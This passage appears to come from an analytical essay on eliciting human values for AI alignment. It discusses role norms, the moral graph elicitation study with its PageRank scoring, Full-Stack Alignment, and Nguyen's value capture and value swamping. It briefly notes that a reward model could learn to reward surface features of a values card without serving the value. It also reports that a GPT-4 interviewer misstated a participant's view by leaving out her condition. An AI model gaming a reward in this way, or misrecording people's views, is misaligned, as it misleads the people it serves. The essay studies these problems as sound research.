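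Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The rater with her two fractions would first evaluate each answer separately for accuracy, brevity and ease of use. She would then weigh these criteria for the situation, perhaps giving ease more weight if the reader is a child. Finally, she would pick an answer, and a comparison records only that pick. But someone weighing poverty in a democracy against security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equal. A single score per option can't express that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a score is good enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort.

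In the paper's second argument, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an AI system should follow the norms of its role, because a person's preferences change with time and context and don't themselves determine which version counts. A good assistant, in their description, doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, and helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is clearly best. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. Different systems would have different norms, and everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its norms.

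They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so a rater's choice is evidence about a standard and not about what she wants for herself. This helps determine whether a preference for longer answers reflects a value or a bias, which votes alone could not settle. If the norm is that an answer should make the point clear to the person who asked, extra length is a fault wherever it doesn't help that person, however much the rater likes it.

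But a scoring sheet that gives a point for restating the question is also a norm for a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a norm needs the agreement of the people it affects, and that a child who has to read the answers might object to this one. Their proposal then depends on how people reach that agreement.

### Building a moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested one procedure, moral graph elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Each participant chose one of three requests to ChatGPT, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old son wouldn't do his homework, and one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. Participants then told a chatbot interviewer built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

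Many people start with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks about a time they lived by the value behind it, or about someone they admire, and asks what they or that person paid attention to. It tries to keep only what matters to the participant for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

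The chatbot writes the result on a "values card", with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. For example, the "Igniting Curiosity" card lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide users toward their passions. If an earlier participant's card seems to express the same value, the new participant sees that card and says how well it fits.

The next step is to compare values. In a given context, one value counts as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. This might be because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other, or balances it with something else that matters. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, a character who wanted to instil discipline realizes that the aim was achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can promote both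 better. Participants read three stories and say whether each character became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.

The arrows form the moral graph. To find the wisest values for a context, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm invented for ranking web pages. In its usual form, the score of a value $v$ is

$$s(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

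where the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows that leave $u$. Suppose that three values each have an arrow to A, that A has one to D, and that two other values each have one to E. Values with no incoming arrows score 0.15. E then scores 0.41, A scores 0.53 and D scores 0.60. D wins with a single arrow because it inherits A's support. A few people who know something better than the popular value can therefore raise it to the top, provided that most of those who read the story agree.

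The study had 500 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They spent a median of 15 minutes each and together produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. 97% of participants arrived at a values card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph. The researchers also tried Pol.is, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's, with two samples of 300. The procedure scored better than Pol.is on questions about legitimacy.

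The researchers found some evidence that the PageRank order gives weight to relevant experience. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy" (22%). As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study shows how people felt about the process and its result, not how an AI system would behave.

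### Requiring more structure

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from AI systems to the institutions around them. It describes how a user's wish for connection becomes engagement for a recommender system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. To keep the original value recognizable through these steps, the paper proposes "thick models of value", which specify the form a value must take but not which values people should hold.

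Edelman and colleagues think plain text has too little structure to represent values. If a user asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to be helpful could reasonably provide them, refuse, or explain the concepts instead. Text can also record slogans, or values that a model suggested and the user merely accepted. They describe four ways a model of values can be more selective. It can restrict what form a value takes, tie the value to situations people have really faced, test whether it serves some basic function, or require it to improve on another value.

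A wish for citations could pass several of these tests. Academics use citation counts to justify decisions, so the wish is connected to practice. One version of the functional test favours considerations that stay beneficial across many people and contexts. That might exclude citation counts, but it would also count against values suited to one setting, such as the improvising comedians' rule of accepting every suggestion. The test of improvement is more promising because it involves looking for omissions. A citation count omits the little-cited paper that taught the academic most, though someone still has to regard that omission as important.

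The paper calls thick models "still mostly theoretical" and says that few implementations exist. Its main worked example is the moral graph, which adds little independent support because the graph's three creators also co-wrote the paper. The paper also leaves open whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations.

### Whether captured values get through

The interview has an advantage over ratings in cases of application capture. The academic who says he values understanding but judges papers by citations would probably mention citations when the chatbot asked what he attended to. If it then asked whether citations matter for their own sake, he might well say no, and the card would record understanding as his value. A system trained on that card would learn from his description of the value instead of the way he applies it.

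The same question fails in wholesale capture. An academic who wants citations for their own sake will truthfully say so, and she will feel well represented by a card that lists them. The test of wisdom may fail too. A person who has learned to exercise by step count no longer needs to ask how her body feels, and she may sincerely believe that counting steps clarified what fitness was about. If most participants have adopted the same metric, they could vote it wiser than the value it replaced.

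GPT-4 could also influence the votes, since its instructions are to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In the example above, D would have had the lowest score instead of the highest if readers had rejected the one story that led to it. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and say they don't know how much. To find out, they could write each story in both directions and show half of the participants the character who moves from curiosity to discipline.

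A card can also simplify what a person said. In one transcript the researchers published, a Christian participant who first wrote that abortion was murder ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed to this only for Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a religion she considered false. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the study's purpose was to build a shared graph. She agreed again, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding the condition. Her condition may be a bad rule for a public chatbot, but the card misstates her view without it.

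Even an accurate card has to be turned into training data. The researchers suggest that people or a language model could rate how well each answer follows the relevant card, and that developers could then use RLHF as usual. This may help because raters would know more exactly what to look for, just as it helped when Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers checked for errors before giving a score. But an answer can have the features listed on a card without serving the value. Under "Igniting Curiosity", a reply that asks a bored child about his passions may score well whether or not he becomes curious. A reward model could learn to reward such questions, and optimization would then produce more of them.

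### What a shared process filters out

Nguyen argues that something can still be lost even if nobody is captured, every card is accurate, and people write the norms together. He calls this process value swamping. As in value capture, an explicit value comes to dominate the agent's reasoning, but here the agent helped produce that value by taking part in a large social process that specifies shared values.

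Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalized example from his own university, where the humanities departments joined forces to defend their budgets. After a long discussion, they settled on two targets: 5% more faculty positions soon and, over a longer period, a 20% increase in the representation of people of color. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and a variety of intellectual interests. Perhaps everyone cared about creativity, but it could not easily become a target because they had no measure of it that a changing group of representatives could track for years.

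No outside institution imposed those targets, and the participants approved of them. Nguyen uses the case to separate two problems that metrics usually combine: a value comes from outside, and it has to work at scale. A group that writes its own values avoids the first problem. But its values must still make sense to everyone in it, so more local knowledge is lost as the group grows, as with hides and acres. He therefore doubts that even good democratic deliberation can combine everyone's knowledge without loss.

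Collectively written constitutions for AI systems seem to lose content by becoming vague, whereas the humanities departments lost it by keeping what they could count, since they had to track their targets. On Pol.is, people only have to agree with a statement, which favours vague ones. When Anthropic collected principles from the public this way, the results included "The AI should be fun" and an instruction to choose the response with the most good qualities. People with very different values can accept such a principle, but the model or its developer still has to decide what it means.

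A moral graph loses less, because it keeps separate values for separate contexts and doesn't need everyone to agree on one list. It still reduced the views of nearly 500 people to 85 cards, about six people per card. In a follow-up, 95% said the merged card represented them well. This suggests the merging worked, but people could only judge the card against what they had managed to put into words.

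A constitution that governs only a chatbot does not by itself meet Nguyen's definition, because it need not dominate anyone's reasoning, but it could come to do so through use. If millions of parents ask the same system about homework and it always answers from "Igniting Curiosity", some may adopt that card as their idea of good parenting. This would be value capture, or value swamping for those who helped write the card.

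Language models might also reduce the loss. Nguyen attributes it partly to the methods institutions now use to combine information, and a model can read thousands of long interviews without turning them into numbers. A group with such a tool might have been able to keep creativity among its aims. But its members would then have to trust the model's judgment of what counts as creative, or ask for a summary they could all check, which would filter the interviews again.

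### Setting values at different levels

Nguyen's own answer is "value federalism". He thinks some values should be shared very widely and others left to communities or individuals, much as a country sets some laws nationally and leaves others to states or cities. People can accept a standardized goal for a joint project without letting it govern the rest of their lives.

A widely shared norm might require a tutor that teaches fractions to give correct answers and be honest about uncertainty. The school could decide which methods the tutor teaches, and each family could decide how much detail the tutor gives. This fits the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that different systems should have different norms. It would also limit swamping, because a norm for one school doesn't need to make sense everywhere.

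Local control would not prevent capture, however. The case for it is that local people know their circumstances best, but a school that has come to judge itself by test scores may no longer use that knowledge. Such a school would probably write a narrower norm for its tutor than a national body would. Families could correct this only if they could see the norm, had the power to change it, and didn't judge the school by its scores too.
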